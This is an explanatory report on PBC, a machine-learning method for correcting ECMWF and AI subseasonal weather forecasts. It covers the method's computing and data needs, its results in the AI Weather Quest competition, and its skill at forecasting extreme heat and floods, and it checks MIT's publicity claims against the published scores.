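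A global grid with cells 1.5° across has 240 columns and 121 rows, or 29,040 cells. PBC corrects air pressure in all of them, and temperature and rainfall only over land, which is about a third. That makes some 49,000 combinations of cell and variable. Each has four limits between quintiles and two target weeks, so Persistence++, the regression half of PBC, has to fit about 390,000 equations:

$$49{,}000 \times 4 \times 2 \approx 390{,}000$$

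Each equation has five weights, which are fitted to about 3,600 past cases, from hindcasts for about 180 dates a year over 20 years. Fitting one equation takes about 200,000 additions and multiplications, so fitting the full set takes around 80 billion. A single processor core that does a billion a second, which is slow by current standards, would finish in 80 seconds.

Debias++, the half that subtracts an average error, needs more computation because it compares three windows of dates. For each of about 540 dates in the past three years, it calculates three averages, over about 290, 570 and 710 earlier cases. Recomputing everything each day would take about 330 billion additions, or five and a half minutes. The program could save most of that time by storing the previous day's results.

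These estimates add up to about seven minutes on one core. Real programs also spend time reading and arranging data, and the released code may be less efficient than these estimates imply. Even if it took ten times as long, it would finish in about 70 minutes, and an ordinary desktop has several cores to share the work.

The data would fit on a desktop too. Weekly averages from 101 runs, for three variables and two weeks, take up about 70 megabytes a day if each number uses four bytes. Twenty years of hindcasts take up about 28 gigabytes. A national weather service that needs forecasts only for its own territory could work with a small fraction of this data, since PBC corrects each cell separately. However, the choice of window in Debias++ depends on average scores, so it might differ for a small area.

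### Developing and testing the method

Research takes much more computing than daily use, because researchers have to test every change to the method on years of past forecasts. Guan and colleagues tested PBC on ECMWF forecasts for 939 dates from 2016 to 2024, retraining it for each one. At seven minutes per date, one test would take about 110 hours on a single core, or a little over two hours on 48. They also repeated the test for other input models and for variations of the method. The keywords of Winn's announcement include Engaging, a shared MIT computing cluster suited to this kind of work.

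The team gave the competition's organisers some details of its hardware. ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble*, the competition's page about the team, lists the largest number of processors used to develop or produce each of the team's three entries. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are the chips commonly used to train neural networks.

| Entry | Method | CPUs | GPUs | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StillLearning | PBC applied to ECMWF | 8–48 | Fewer than 4 | Small cluster |
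| Huracan | PoET | 48–1,000 | 64–256 | Cloud |
| MicroDuet | PBC applied to ECMWF and to PoET | 48–1,000 | 64–256 | Cloud |

StillLearning does not name PBC, but its description matches the method, and the team cites the PBC preprint as its publication. The figures are maximums in broad ranges and include development, so a user who only wants to run the code may need much less. They are consistent with the estimate above that PBC needs no GPU.

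Almost all the GPUs in the MicroDuet entry must therefore be for PoET. The version the team adapted for subseasonal forecasts has about 27 million weights, trained on hindcasts for 2004 to 2022. These weights all depend on one another, so training has to adjust them together over many passes through the data. PBC has about 2 million weights for the whole world, and each group of five needs only its own short calculation.

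PoET also needs more data than PBC, because it uses every available variable in the subseasonal archive, while PBC needs only past and present values of the variable it corrects. The Huracan team called data processing "the single biggest challenge", with terabytes to handle even on the coarse 1.5° grid.

### Getting today's forecast

A user of PBC needs a new ensemble every day. Guan and colleagues took their ensembles from the Subseasonal to Seasonal (S2S) Prediction Project Database, an archive hosted by ECMWF of forecasts from weather centres around the world. They downloaded weekly averages through a data library at the International Research Institute for Climate and Society, so they did not have to process six weeks of daily maps.

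The archive is free, but it is meant for research, and forecasts appear in it late. The delay was originally three weeks. With a delay that long, a forecast for week 3 would arrive on day 22, after that week had begun, and a forecast for week 4 would arrive only four days before that week began.

The delay is now much shorter, judging by the team's experience in the competition. The team told ECMWF that delayed access to its forecasts forced them to prepare every entry at the weekend. The competition's target weeks begin on Mondays, and week 3 begins on day 19 of the forecast, so day 1 is a Thursday. If the team used Thursday's runs, the data arrived two or three days late. By Saturday, week 3 was 16 days away rather than 18.

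Two days out of 18 matter little for many uses, but a weather service that issues a bulletin every Thursday would have to move it to the weekend or base it on an older forecast. A service should also confirm that the archive's terms allow daily operational use.

The alternative is to get the forecast directly from ECMWF. In October 2025 the centre put its real-time forecasts under an open licence that allows commercial use as long as users give credit. The information is now free, but ECMWF can charge for delivering it, and only part of the catalogue is free to download. A service that wants all 101 runs on the day of issue may therefore have to pay for delivery. The price depends on how much data it orders, and PBC needs only three variables on a coarse grid, so its order would be small.

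### Getting the hindcasts

The team downloaded hindcasts from the same archive in the same way. Hindcasts have to be available before the forecast is. ECMWF's routine correction uses nine hindcast dates, four of them later than the forecast's own date. With hindcasts every second day, the last is about eight days after it. ECMWF can prepare them in advance because they don't need today's weather.

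A user needs hindcasts from the same model that produces the forecasts, because each model has its own errors. Upgrades to the model change those errors, so the user also needs new hindcasts after an upgrade.

### Getting recent observations

PBC is trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus programme. The data are free, and the licence allows commercial use if users credit the source. A preliminary version appears about five days after the weather it describes, and the final version follows two to three months later. The competition uses the preliminary version to score forecasts.

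The five-day delay in preliminary ERA5 data affects the method. For a forecast issued on 22 June, Persistence++ needs weather data up to 21 June, but the preliminary data reach only to about 17 June, so the last four days are missing. Guan and colleagues did not allow for this delay in their tests on past years, so those tests were slightly easier than daily use.

A user could fill the gap with ECMWF's own analysis of the latest weather, or train PBC on an earlier week with complete data. Using an earlier week would slightly weaken the link between recent weather and the target week, but would leave the rest of the method unchanged. Waiting until the Sunday after a Thursday forecast also helps, because the preliminary data then reach about Tuesday, about a day short of the Wednesday that ends the week PBC needs. The team's competition results already include the effect of real delays, so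 the problem can't be serious.

Guan and colleagues note that PBC could also learn from a record of past weather other than ERA5. A country could correct forecasts towards its own measurements if they are good and cover enough years.

### When the data fail

Even experts can have trouble with the input data. The team told the competition's organisers that its scheduled downloads of ECMWF forecasts sometimes failed, apparently because the files appeared later than expected. It also said that a fault in the input data led it to submit forecasts in the March to May 2026 season that were worse than they should have been.

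The team also could not reproduce the observations used to score the competition. The organisers take these from ECMWF's internal archive, which the team could not access. The versions the team built from the public Copernicus service always differed "by a significant margin". PBC was therefore trained on different observations from those used to score it, which probably reduced its skill somewhat.

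Fixing these problems requires checks that detect missing or damaged files before PBC uses them, not a faster computer. The team listed these checks as the main improvement it wanted to make. A wrong file is particularly dangerous for a method that retrains every day, because the error can enter both that day's forecast and the correction.

### A free alternative from the United States

A user who can't wait for the archive or pay for delivery could apply PBC to the US ensemble, GEFS. NOAA publishes GEFS forecasts on the day of issue, free and without restrictions. Version 12, introduced in 2020, makes 31 runs a day that extend to 35 days, enough to cover week 4.

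Its hindcasts are less useful than ECMWF's. They cover a fixed period, 2000 to 2019, and the ones long enough for weeks 3 and 4 start only once a week. A 29-day window would contain about 80 of them, compared with 290 for ECMWF. ECMWF's hindcasts for neighbouring dates cover much of the same weather, so the difference in information is smaller than the difference in number. But a correction based on hindcasts that end in 2019 misses the most recent warming, unless the user adds real forecasts from later years.

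PBC accepts forecasts from any model, but Guan and colleagues report no results for PBC applied to GEFS. ABC improved forecasts from CFSv2, an older US model, so PBC would probably improve GEFS forecasts too. A user would have to measure the improvement rather than assume the accuracy reported for ECMWF.

### What can be reproduced for free

The tests of PBC on ECMWF's forecasts for 2016 to 2024 are the easiest part to repeat. The code, the archived forecasts, ERA5 and the flood catalogue the team used are all free, and delays in getting the data don't matter for past years. Anyone with a good desktop and enough time could check the main results.

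Users can also produce live forecasts from PBC and ECMWF for free if they can accept a delay of a few days and the archive's terms allow the intended use. Same-day forecasts may carry a delivery charge.

How much of MicroDuet, the competition entry, a user can reproduce this way depends on the variable, because the team weighted its two components differently for each:

| Variable | PBC applied to ECMWF | PBC applied to PoET | Can a user reproduce it without PoET? |
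|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Temperature | 50% | 50% | Only half of it |
| Air pressure | 0% | 100% | No |

For flood planning, a weather service could run the same rainfall method that the team entered in the competition without a GPU, because it uses only the part of the system that needs little computing power. For heat and cold, a service without GPUs would get only one of the two forecasts that the team averaged.

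To reproduce the rest, a user would need a trained copy of PoET for subseasonal forecasts. The basic code is free, but the team changed both the network and the way it processes data, and retraining it would require terabytes of data and rented GPUs. Correcting AIFS-SUBS instead would similarly require either a trained copy of that model or the computing power to train one with the free training code.

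Only a few large weather centres can reproduce the ECMWF ensemble. PBC users can choose where to run the correction, but they still rely on ECMWF, or a centre like it, to keep producing and openly sharing forecasts and hindcasts.

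## How much better are the corrected forecasts?

PBC improved every forecasting system its developers applied it to. The gains are often large as percentages but small in absolute terms, because uncorrected forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 have little skill. On the RPSS scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than climatology, even good global scores are only about 0.2 for temperature and less than 0.1 for rainfall.

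MicroDuet, the competition entry that includes PBC, came first in live forecasting in autumn 2025 and winter 2025/26. It was not among the top scorers that ECMWF named for spring 2026.

### Nine years of ECMWF forecasts

The longest test covers ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 2016 to 2024. Guan and colleagues scored 939 weeks, beginning on each Monday and Friday. They compared three versions of the same ensemble: the raw forecast, debiased ECMWF (with the centre's routine correction) and PBC.

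| Variable | PBC against raw ECMWF | PBC against debiased ECMWF | Grid cells where PBC beat debiased ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Negative skill became positive | 26–38% more skill | 91–92% |
| Air pressure | Negative skill became positive | 16–33% more skill | 89–91% |
| Rainfall | Three times the skill | Near-zero skill became positive | 98% |

The comparison with debiased ECMWF forecasts matters most, because forecasting centres already correct their forecasts this way and almost any correction looks good compared with a raw forecast.

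In the winter of 2025/26, ECMWF's temperature forecasts scored 0.062 in week 3 and 0.036 in week 4, according to slides from ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). A gain of 26–38% would have added 0.01 to 0.02 to those scores. For rainfall, a percentage gain over debiased ECMWF would be meaningless because the starting score is so close to zero. A rise from 0.001 to 0.05, for example, would be an improvement of 4,900%.

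PBC beat debiased ECMWF in all four seasons and in every region that Guan and colleagues examined, but it failed to improve temperature or pressure forecasts in 8–11% of grid cells. A cell counts as improved even if the gain is tiny, and its corrected forecast may still be no better than climatology. A national weather service should therefore test PBC on its own territory before relying on the global average.

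Each of the 939 target weeks shares three or four days with the next, and an El Niño can influence dozens of weeks in a row. The uncertainty about the gains is therefore probably larger than it would be for 939 independent cases. But the gains appear in both forecast weeks and in all seasons and regions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A greater concern is that the researchers could see how different designs performed on 2016 to 2024 before choosing one, even though PBC was never trained on the weather it was predicting. For example, they start one half of PBC from the raw forecast for rainfall but from the routinely corrected forecast for temperature. Choices like this can fit past data better than future data. PBC has few such settings, which limits the problem, but only live forecasts can rule it out.

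### PoET and AIFS-SUBS

PoET is a neural network that adjusts each run in an ensemble based on all the others. The team's slides in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) list 2024 scores for both PoET and the raw ECMWF forecasts it corrected. Guan and colleagues then applied PBC to PoET's output for the same year. The last column below combines the two sources, assuming that their scores cover the same forecasts.

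| Forecast | Raw ECMWF | PoET | Further gain from PBC | PoET plus PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, week 3 | −0.076 | 0.189 | 5–7% | 0.20 |
| Temperature, week 4 | −0.098 | 0.167 | 5–7% | 0.18 |
| Pressure, week 3 | −0.090 | 0.098 | 15–24% | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pressure, week 4 | −0.117 | 0.066 | 15–24% | 0.08 |
| Rainfall, week 3 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 70–96% | 0.07–0.08 |
| Rainfall, week 4 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 70–96% | 0.05–0.06 |

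PoET had already removed most of the correctable error in temperature, so PBC added only about 0.01 to the RPSS. PBC nearly doubled the skill for rainfall, which PoET had barely improved. The rainfall gains in RPSS are about 0.03 to 0.04 in week 3 and 0.02 to 0.03 in week 4.

Part of the temperature skill comes from global warming rather than from knowledge of the weeks ahead. The climatology covers the previous 20 years, and 2024 was the warmest year on record at the time, so more than one week in five fell in the warmest quintile. The earlier example forecast, whose chances rise from 10% for the coldest quintile to 30% for the warmest, has a skill of 0.08 when its odds are right. In a place where warming had shifted the climate that far, a forecaster could issue those same odds every week without looking at the atmosphere and still score 0.08, which is higher than ECMWF's temperature score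 in winter 2025/26.

Debiased ECMWF also benefits from the warming trend, so the trend alone doesn't explain why PBC beats it. But PBC also corrects the forecast where the model underestimates the trend, which may account for some of its advantage for temperature. The gains for rainfall and pressure are harder to explain this way.

AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model for this range, doesn't use a physics-based forecast as input. It forecasts in one-day steps, four times as long as those of ECMWF's shorter-range AI model, so errors have fewer chances to build up. On 4 December 2026, Snell announced that ECMWF had begun running it in real time as an experiment, with public charts on its website. ECMWF also released the trained weights, so PBC users no longer have to train the model themselves to correct its forecasts.

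Snell reports that AIFS-SUBS is as skilful as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from week 2 to week 6 and has much smaller systematic errors. It also predicts the cloud patterns of the Madden–Julian oscillation skilfully for about eight days longer.

Guan and colleagues applied PBC to AIFS-SUBS forecasts for 179 dates in 2025. The correction tripled the skill for temperature in week 4 and for rainfall in week 3, and doubled it for pressure in week 4. It also improved the other three results, but they did not quantify those gains. The improvements are among the largest in the paper but also among the least certain, because they come from one year. According to Snell, a single year is not enough to assess AIFS-SUBS fully, since much of its skill comes from events that happen only a few times a year. ECMWF kept five years of data out of the model's training for this reason.

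The released model also differs from the one in the PBC test. ECMWF adjusted the released version using its own operational weather analyses, while the tested version was trained only on ERA5. The gains from PBC may therefore differ.

Guan and colleagues also compared ECMWF forecasts corrected with PBC to forecasts from FuXi-S2S, an AI model whose developers had reported better results than ECMWF's. Over 2017 to 2021, the corrected ECMWF forecasts were better in at least 96% of grid cells for every variable and week. FuXi-S2S had only a simple correction based on its own hindcasts, so part of the difference may come from the better correction rather than a better model.

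### Live results in the AI Weather Quest

Teams in the AI Weather Quest must submit their forecasts before the weather happens, so they can't benefit from hindsight. ECMWF launched the competition in August 2025. Each week, a team can enter up to three models, which give probabilities for the five quintiles of temperature, rainfall and pressure around the world in weeks 3 and 4. ECMWF scores pressure everywhere but temperature and rainfall only over land. It updates the public rankings every Friday and names the leading teams after each 13-week season. To calculate the season's score, it adds up the errors from all 13 weeks, then compares the total with climatology's.

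In autumn 2025, MicroDuet came first for all three variables in both weeks. It beat the corrected forecasts of ECMWF and the weather agencies of the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan, as well as the average of all six. It also beat three versions of ECMWF's AI model and the entries of 34 other teams. But only 13 of the 35 teams qualified for the overall ranking, which requires forecasts of every variable throughout the season.

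MicroDuet's most impressive result was for rainfall. Forecasts from all six centres scored below climatology. Averaging them gave positive skill, but MicroDuet had twice as much in week 3 and three times as much in week 4. Its rainfall forecast is PBC applied to ECMWF, so this is a direct live test of the released method. The temperature and pressure results are a less direct test because those forecasts also use PoET, whose own scores suggest that it produced much of the improvement.

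In winter, 37 teams took part and 18 qualified for the overall ranking. MicroDuet came first again in both weeks and was the only entry to beat the six-centre average for all three variables. ECMWF (2026) reported in a press release that MicroEnsemble finished "just above" LP, the one-person team of Lu Peng, an engineer at the Jiangsu Climate Center in China. Peng's model, LPM, came second in week 3 and third in week 4.

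LPM is even simpler than PBC. It averages two versions of ECMWF's forecast. One uses quintile limits from ECMWF's hindcasts, like the routine correction, and the other uses limits from ERA5. For temperature and pressure, Lu Peng first subtracts the average error of the past three or four weeks from the second version. For rainfall there is no such step, and the method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. The slides from the winter webinar give LPM's scores:

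| Winter 2025/26 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 4 | LPM, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Pressure | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Rainfall | 0.013 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.046 |
| Average of the three | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

PBC improves rainfall forecasts, but a weather service could probably get a large part of that improvement with less effort. LPM's rainfall scores show that a very simple change can help a lot where the routine correction does badly. LPM did worse than ECMWF for pressure, while MicroDuet did better for all three variables.

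Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, tested whether the differences could be due to chance by comparing the scores of the best model of each type with ECMWF's in each of the 26 weeks of autumn and winter. MicroDuet was significantly better for every variable in both forecast weeks. The best purely AI model and the best hybrid of AI and physics were significantly better only for rainfall. MicroEnsemble describes MicroDuet as the only submission to achieve this, which goes slightly further than the published test, because the test covered one model of each type rather than all 74.

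MicroDuet's success did not clearly continue in spring. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026. CMAandFDU, a team from China's weather agency and Fudan University, had come second in autumn. MicroEnsemble had trouble with faulty input data in spring, which may explain its absence from the list, but its rivals may also have caught up. The list ends with spring. ECMWF's newsletter (2026) scheduled the final awards event of the first year for 24 September and said ECMWF planned to keep scoring forecasts from September to November.

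MicroDuet's live record is therefore two clear wins followed by a weaker season. That is not enough for operational use, because a weather service issues forecasts all year, and a data fault that lowers a team's ranking would leave the service without good warnings for a season.

### Does PBC double accuracy?

Winn wrote in MIT's announcement that PBC "doubled forecasting accuracy" when the researchers applied it to a gold-standard model. Three different comparisons could lie behind this:

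| Comparison | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| PBC applied to ECMWF, against debiased ECMWF | 26–38% for temperature, 16–33% for pressure |
| PBC applied to AIFS-SUBS, against AIFS-SUBS | "Doubles" overall; two or three times in the results with figures |
| MicroDuet, against debiased ECMWF | "Doubles" overall |

In the preprint, "gold standard" refers to ECMWF's physics-based model. For temperature and pressure, PBC did not come close to doubling that model's skill after the routine correction. In the preprint's abstract, "doubles" applies to AIFS-SUBS. The third comparison comes from MicroEnsemble and covers the whole competition system, including PoET.

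The winter scores support the third claim for week 4. LPM averaged 0.035, twice ECMWF's 0.017, and MicroDuet scored higher than LPM. In week 3, MicroDuet would have needed 0.087 to double ECMWF's average. It scored higher than LPM's 0.067, but a score "just above" that would be about 50% higher than ECMWF's.

Doubling a forecast's skill also does not double its accuracy. RPSS measures how much smaller a forecast's errors are than climatology's, so a score of 0.06 means they are 6% smaller. Raising the score from 0.06 to 0.12 doubles the skill but reduces the forecast's error by only about 6%, from 94% to 88% of climatology's. Someone who hears that accuracy has doubled might expect half as many wrong forecasts, a far larger improvement than any PBC has achieved.

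### Was it the first to beat climatology?

In the team's own results, other forecasts also beat climatology, which contradicts Winn's claim that the new forecasts "for the first time beat climatologic averages between two and six weeks". From 2016 to 2024, debiased ECMWF had positive average skill for temperature and pressure in both weeks, and even the raw forecasts had positive skill for rainfall. In the competition, the average of the six centres also beat climatology for rainfall.

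Other machine-learning methods also did so. Talib and colleagues counted five models with positive overall skill in both weeks in autumn and seven in winter. In *Improving Subseasonal to Seasonal Global 2-m Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts*, Mengist and Seo (2026) corrected ECMWF forecasts for 2020 with a neural network called ResU-Net. Its global skill was positive for both temperature and rainfall in each of the first six weeks. Their journal paper came out in March 2026, a month before the PBC preprint.

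The claim may be a simplified version of the preprint's statement that leading physics-based and AI ensembles "routinely underperform the climatological average" at this range, especially outside the tropics. This is true of raw temperature and pressure forecasts, and of rainfall forecasts after the routine correction. PBC's achievement is to give ECMWF's forecasts positive average skill for all three variables in both weeks. This spares a weather service from having to decide for each variable whether the model is better than the historical record.

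### How good are the forecasts for weeks five and six?

The announcement describes PBC as a method for forecasts "two to six weeks" ahead, and the headline of CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* (2026) also gives six weeks as the upper limit. But the tests in the preprint cover only days 19 to 32, from late in the third week to the middle of the fifth. The AI Weather Quest also stops at day 32.

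PBC can be applied to later weeks, since ECMWF's forecasts run to day 46 and the method accepts any lead time. The evidence on how much skill it would have there comes from other methods, including its predecessor, ABC. *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, an article by ABC's developers, describes its use on two-week averages for weeks 3–4 and 5–6. However, ABC's tests covered only the contiguous United States and used a different score from PBC's.

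Mengist and Seo provide global results for single weeks. They trained ResU-Net on hindcasts for 2000 to 2019, using 22 inputs that included winds, humidity and ocean temperatures, and tested it on 2020:

| Global skill in 2020 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, ECMWF | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.002 | −0.008 |
| Temperature, ResU-Net | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
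| Rainfall, ECMWF | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| Rainfall, ResU-Net | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

These scores show that another correction can double ECMWF's temperature skill in week 3, and that a little skill can remain in weeks 5 and 6. It's unclear from them whether ResU-Net or PBC is better, because they use three categories instead of five, and week 3 here means days 15 to 21.

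That remaining skill varies by region. For temperature in week 6, ResU-Net scored 0.056 in the tropics, 0.025 in the Northern Hemisphere and 0.003 in the Southern Hemisphere. Its global score barely fell between weeks 5 and 6. This would make sense if most of the skill came from warming or from ocean temperatures, which change little in a week. Mengist and Seo found that sea surface temperature was among the most important inputs for temperature from week 4 onwards.

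AIFS-SUBS adds little to this evidence. Snell found that it matches ECMWF's physics-based model up to week 6, but a model with almost no skill can match ECMWF's in week 6. PBC would probably improve both models in weeks 5 and 6, because systematic errors persist at that range. But emergency managers should not assume from the published results for weeks 3 and 4 that a week 6 forecast will be as reliable.

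### Who has checked the results?

Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the results. The PBC team ran all the tests on past data. Joshua Talib and Jakob Schloer, the ECMWF scientists on the PBC team, also co-wrote the ECMWF article that named MicroDuet the leading entry. Talib helps run the competition, and ECMWF benefits when its forecasts look more useful.

There are also reasons to trust the ranking. ECMWF's own AI team, led by Schloer, lost to MicroDuet, and the results make ECMWF's routine correction look poor. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), the centre does the scoring internally but publishes all the scripts. Soukayna Mouatadid, one of PBC's lead authors, sits on the advisory board, but so does Bo Lu, who co-leads the rival CMAandFDU team. According to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026), the centre released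 every winter forecast so that anyone could verify the scores, which would make an error in the rankings fairly easy to find.

Outside forecasters have commented favourably. Ken Mahan, a *Boston Globe* meteorologist, wrote that the technique could "significantly improve weather predictions and storm forecasts" (MIT News, *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*). In *Forbes*, Marshall Shepherd highlighted PBC as a tool that could extend forecasts beyond two weeks (MIT News, *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast*). MIT selected both comments for its own press page, and such comments carry much less weight than scores. An independent rerun of the code on ECMWF's archive would be stronger evidence.

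The competition's second year should make the forecasts easier to check. ECMWF plans to add scores for separate regions and to publish each forecast as soon as the weekly deadline passes, instead of waiting until the season ends. If MicroEnsemble keeps competing, forecasters could compare MicroDuet with their own forecasts each week, before the weather arrives.

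## How well do they warn of heat waves and floods?

PBC improves forecasts of very warm and very wet weeks, including rainfall forecasts for weeks in which floods began. Judah Cohen considers the better forecasts of extreme weather the most significant finding of the *Nature* paper (Lapointe, 2026, *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*). But the tests used average temperature and total rainfall over a week, so they do not show how often PBC would have warned of a dangerous heat wave or an overflowing river.

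### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

Guan and colleagues score forecasts of extremes with the Brier skill score (BSS), which applies to a single event that either happens or doesn't:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (p - o)^2}{\sum (c - o)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability of the event, $c$ is climatology's probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The sums cover all places and dates, and larger grid cells count for more. The scale has the same meaning as for RPSS.

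The researchers count a week as extreme if it is above the 95th percentile for that place and time of year, or below the 5th. Climatology therefore gives each kind of extreme a 5% chance. If a forecast gives a 15% chance of an extremely warm week and the week is extremely warm, the forecast's squared error is 0.7225, compared with 0.9025 for climatology. If the week isn't extremely warm, the forecast does worse than climatology, with an error of 0.0225 against 0.0025. When 15% is the right probability, the forecast's average error is 0.1275 and climatology's is 0.1375, which gives the forecast a skill of 0.07. A forecast that correctly triples the usual odds still gets a low score because the event usually doesn't happen.

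### The most extreme 5% of weeks

Guan and colleagues trained PBC on ranges of 5% and tested it on ECMWF forecasts for the same 939 weeks from 2016 to 2024 as before. The week 3 results for extreme highs were:

| Extreme | Skill of debiased ECMWF | Skill of PBC | Grid cells where PBC did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very warm week | 0.07 | About 0.11 (51% higher) | 85% |
| Very high pressure | 0.05 | About 0.07 (39% higher) | 89% |
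| Very wet week | Little or none | Positive | 96% |

PBC also produced positive skill for very cold, very dry and very low-pressure weeks, where the forecasts it started from had little or none. The gains in week 4 were similar.

An invented example shows what a rise from 0.07 to 0.11 might mean. Suppose a forecaster flags one week in ten as risky. Extreme warmth follows in 22% of the flagged weeks and about 3% of the others, and the forecaster gives exactly these odds. The skill is 0.07. If extreme warmth instead follows in 26% of the flagged weeks and slightly fewer of the others, the skill rises to 0.10, close to PBC's. The flagged weeks now include about half of all extreme weeks, up from 44%, but roughly three out of four flags are still false alarms. Other combinations of odds could produce the same scores, and Guan and colleagues do not report hits and false alarms separately.

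As with the quintile forecasts, some of the skill for warm weeks comes from climate change. If warming has made weeks above the old 95th percentile twice as common, a forecaster who says "10%" every week scores 0.03.

The named events the team has published as examples involve winter weather. On 20 November 2025, MicroDuet's week 4 forecast indicated the cold outbreak that reached the eastern United States in mid-December, but debiased ECMWF missed it. Mouatadid and colleagues describe other successful forecasts of winter extremes in the eastern United States and Europe, which they shared on social media in advance. These cases show that PBC-based forecasts can sometimes give several weeks' notice of severe cold, but without a list of false alarms, they don't show how often such a warning is right.

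### Rainfall in weeks when floods began

Guan and colleagues took flood records from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), a disaster catalogue run by the United Nations and the European Commission. They kept floods from January 2016 to May 2026 that began on a date for which they had an ECMWF forecast, which left 2,435 for week 3 and 2,428 for week 4.

The researchers drew a box of 20° of latitude by 20° of longitude around the centre of each flood. They then scored the forecast chance of extreme rainfall (a total above the 95th percentile) in every grid cell in the box for the seven days from the flood's start. They repeated the test for the 88 floods that GDACS rates as severe, meaning that more than 100 people died or more than 80,000 were displaced.

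| Floods | Skill of raw ECMWF | Skill of debiased ECMWF | Gain from PBC over raw ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04–0.06 | Near zero | 76–92% |
| Severe | 0.04–0.07 | Same as raw or lower | 86–150% |

With these gains, PBC's skill for all floods is roughly 0.07 to 0.12. The gains also support, at least for rainfall, Cohen's remark to Lapointe that earlier corrections had made forecasts of extreme weather worse. A flood agency that already uses debiased ECMWF rainfall forecasts would have a good reason to switch to PBC.

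The result for severe floods is less certain because there are only 88. A flood's death toll also depends on how many people live in its path and how well protected they are, so a "severe" flood does not necessarily involve heavier rain.

Recent floods have more influence on the results than the ten-year period suggests. Until July 2023, only floods that began on a Monday or Friday could match a forecast. Since then, floods that began on any day could. If GDACS recorded floods at a steady rate, more than half of the sample comes from the last three years.

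The floods are also not fully independent. Two floods that begin in neighbouring countries in the same week share much of the same rainfall forecast, but the researchers' significance test for floods counts them as separate cases. The test may therefore overstate how certain the gains are.

### False alarms

The flood test covers only weeks when a flood happened, which gives an advantage to any forecast that predicts extreme rain too often. Suppose that 15% of the grid cells in the flood boxes had extreme rainfall, compared with 5% in ordinary weeks. A useless forecast that says "10%" everywhere, every week, would then score as follows:

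| | All weeks | Flood weeks only |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with extreme rainfall | 5% | 15% |
| Climatology's average squared error | 0.0475 | 0.1375 |
| The useless forecast's average squared error | 0.0500 | 0.1300 |
| The useless forecast's skill | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The 15% is invented, but it shows that a forecast with no information about the coming weather could match raw ECMWF's score in the flood test. If raw ECMWF forecasts extreme rainfall too often, removing the excess would lower its score in flood weeks, which might also explain part of the drop after the routine correction.

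PBC's gain probably doesn't come only from predicting more rain everywhere. A forecast that exaggerated the risk everywhere would have lost skill in the global test of extremes, which covers weeks with and without floods. PBC's skill for very wet weeks was positive there too. But the global test doesn't measure false alarms for floods either, because most weeks of extreme rainfall don't cause a disaster. A planner can't tell from these results how many alarms PBC would have raised for each flood it caught.

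### An extreme week and a heat wave

Any one place has between two and three weeks a year in the top 5%. If a city has a dangerous heat wave once in ten summers, it happens in about one summer week in 130. Skill at forecasting top-5% weeks does not guarantee skill at forecasting these rarer heat waves.

The cutoff for the top 5% also varies with the time of year, so a mild week in January can count as extremely warm even though it threatens nobody's health. Guan and colleagues report the score for warm extremes over the whole year, so summer heat contributes only part of it.

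A weekly average can also hide a dangerous peak. Four days at 24 °C followed by three at 31 °C have the same average as seven days at 27 °C. PBC's published forecasts include neither humidity nor night-time temperature. Humid air makes heat more dangerous because sweat evaporates less, and hot nights keep people from recovering.

PBC's grid cells are also much larger than a city. A cell may contain a hot inland city, a cool coast and a mountain range, so its average may look unremarkable even when the city is dangerously hot. A health department would need to know how the cell's average relates to temperatures in its own neighbourhoods.

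Researchers could train PBC on rarer events, but there is little data on them. Debias++'s narrowest window contains roughly 83 separate weeks, of which about four are in the top 5% and fewer than one is in the top 1%. Persistence++ uses about 1,040 weeks from all seasons, of which about ten are in the top 1%.

Each hindcast also has only 11 runs, too few to represent rare events well. Even if a model produced extreme weeks as often as they occur, about 57% of its hindcasts would have no run in the top 5%, assuming the runs were independent. A correction for rarer heat would probably have to combine data from neighbouring cells, which PBC does not do.

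### How far ahead can forecasters see extreme heat?

Independent tests at shorter ranges suggest how well such forecasts might warn of extreme heat. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tests six AI models and three physics-based models 10 to 15 days ahead. It covers six periods of exceptional heat, including the 2021 "heat dome" over the Pacific Northwest and the 2022 heat waves in Europe and South Asia, and defines extreme heat as a temperature at least two standard deviations above normal for the place, date and time of day.

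AIFS, ECMWF's shorter-range AI model, correctly predicted more of the extreme heat worldwide than any other AI model, but only 17.7% of it ten days ahead and 11.2% fifteen days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model correctly predicted more than AIFS, although it predicted 15–20% fewer hot extremes overall than occurred. The US model correctly predicted the most, 37% at ten days, partly because it predicted about 40% too many hot extremes overall.

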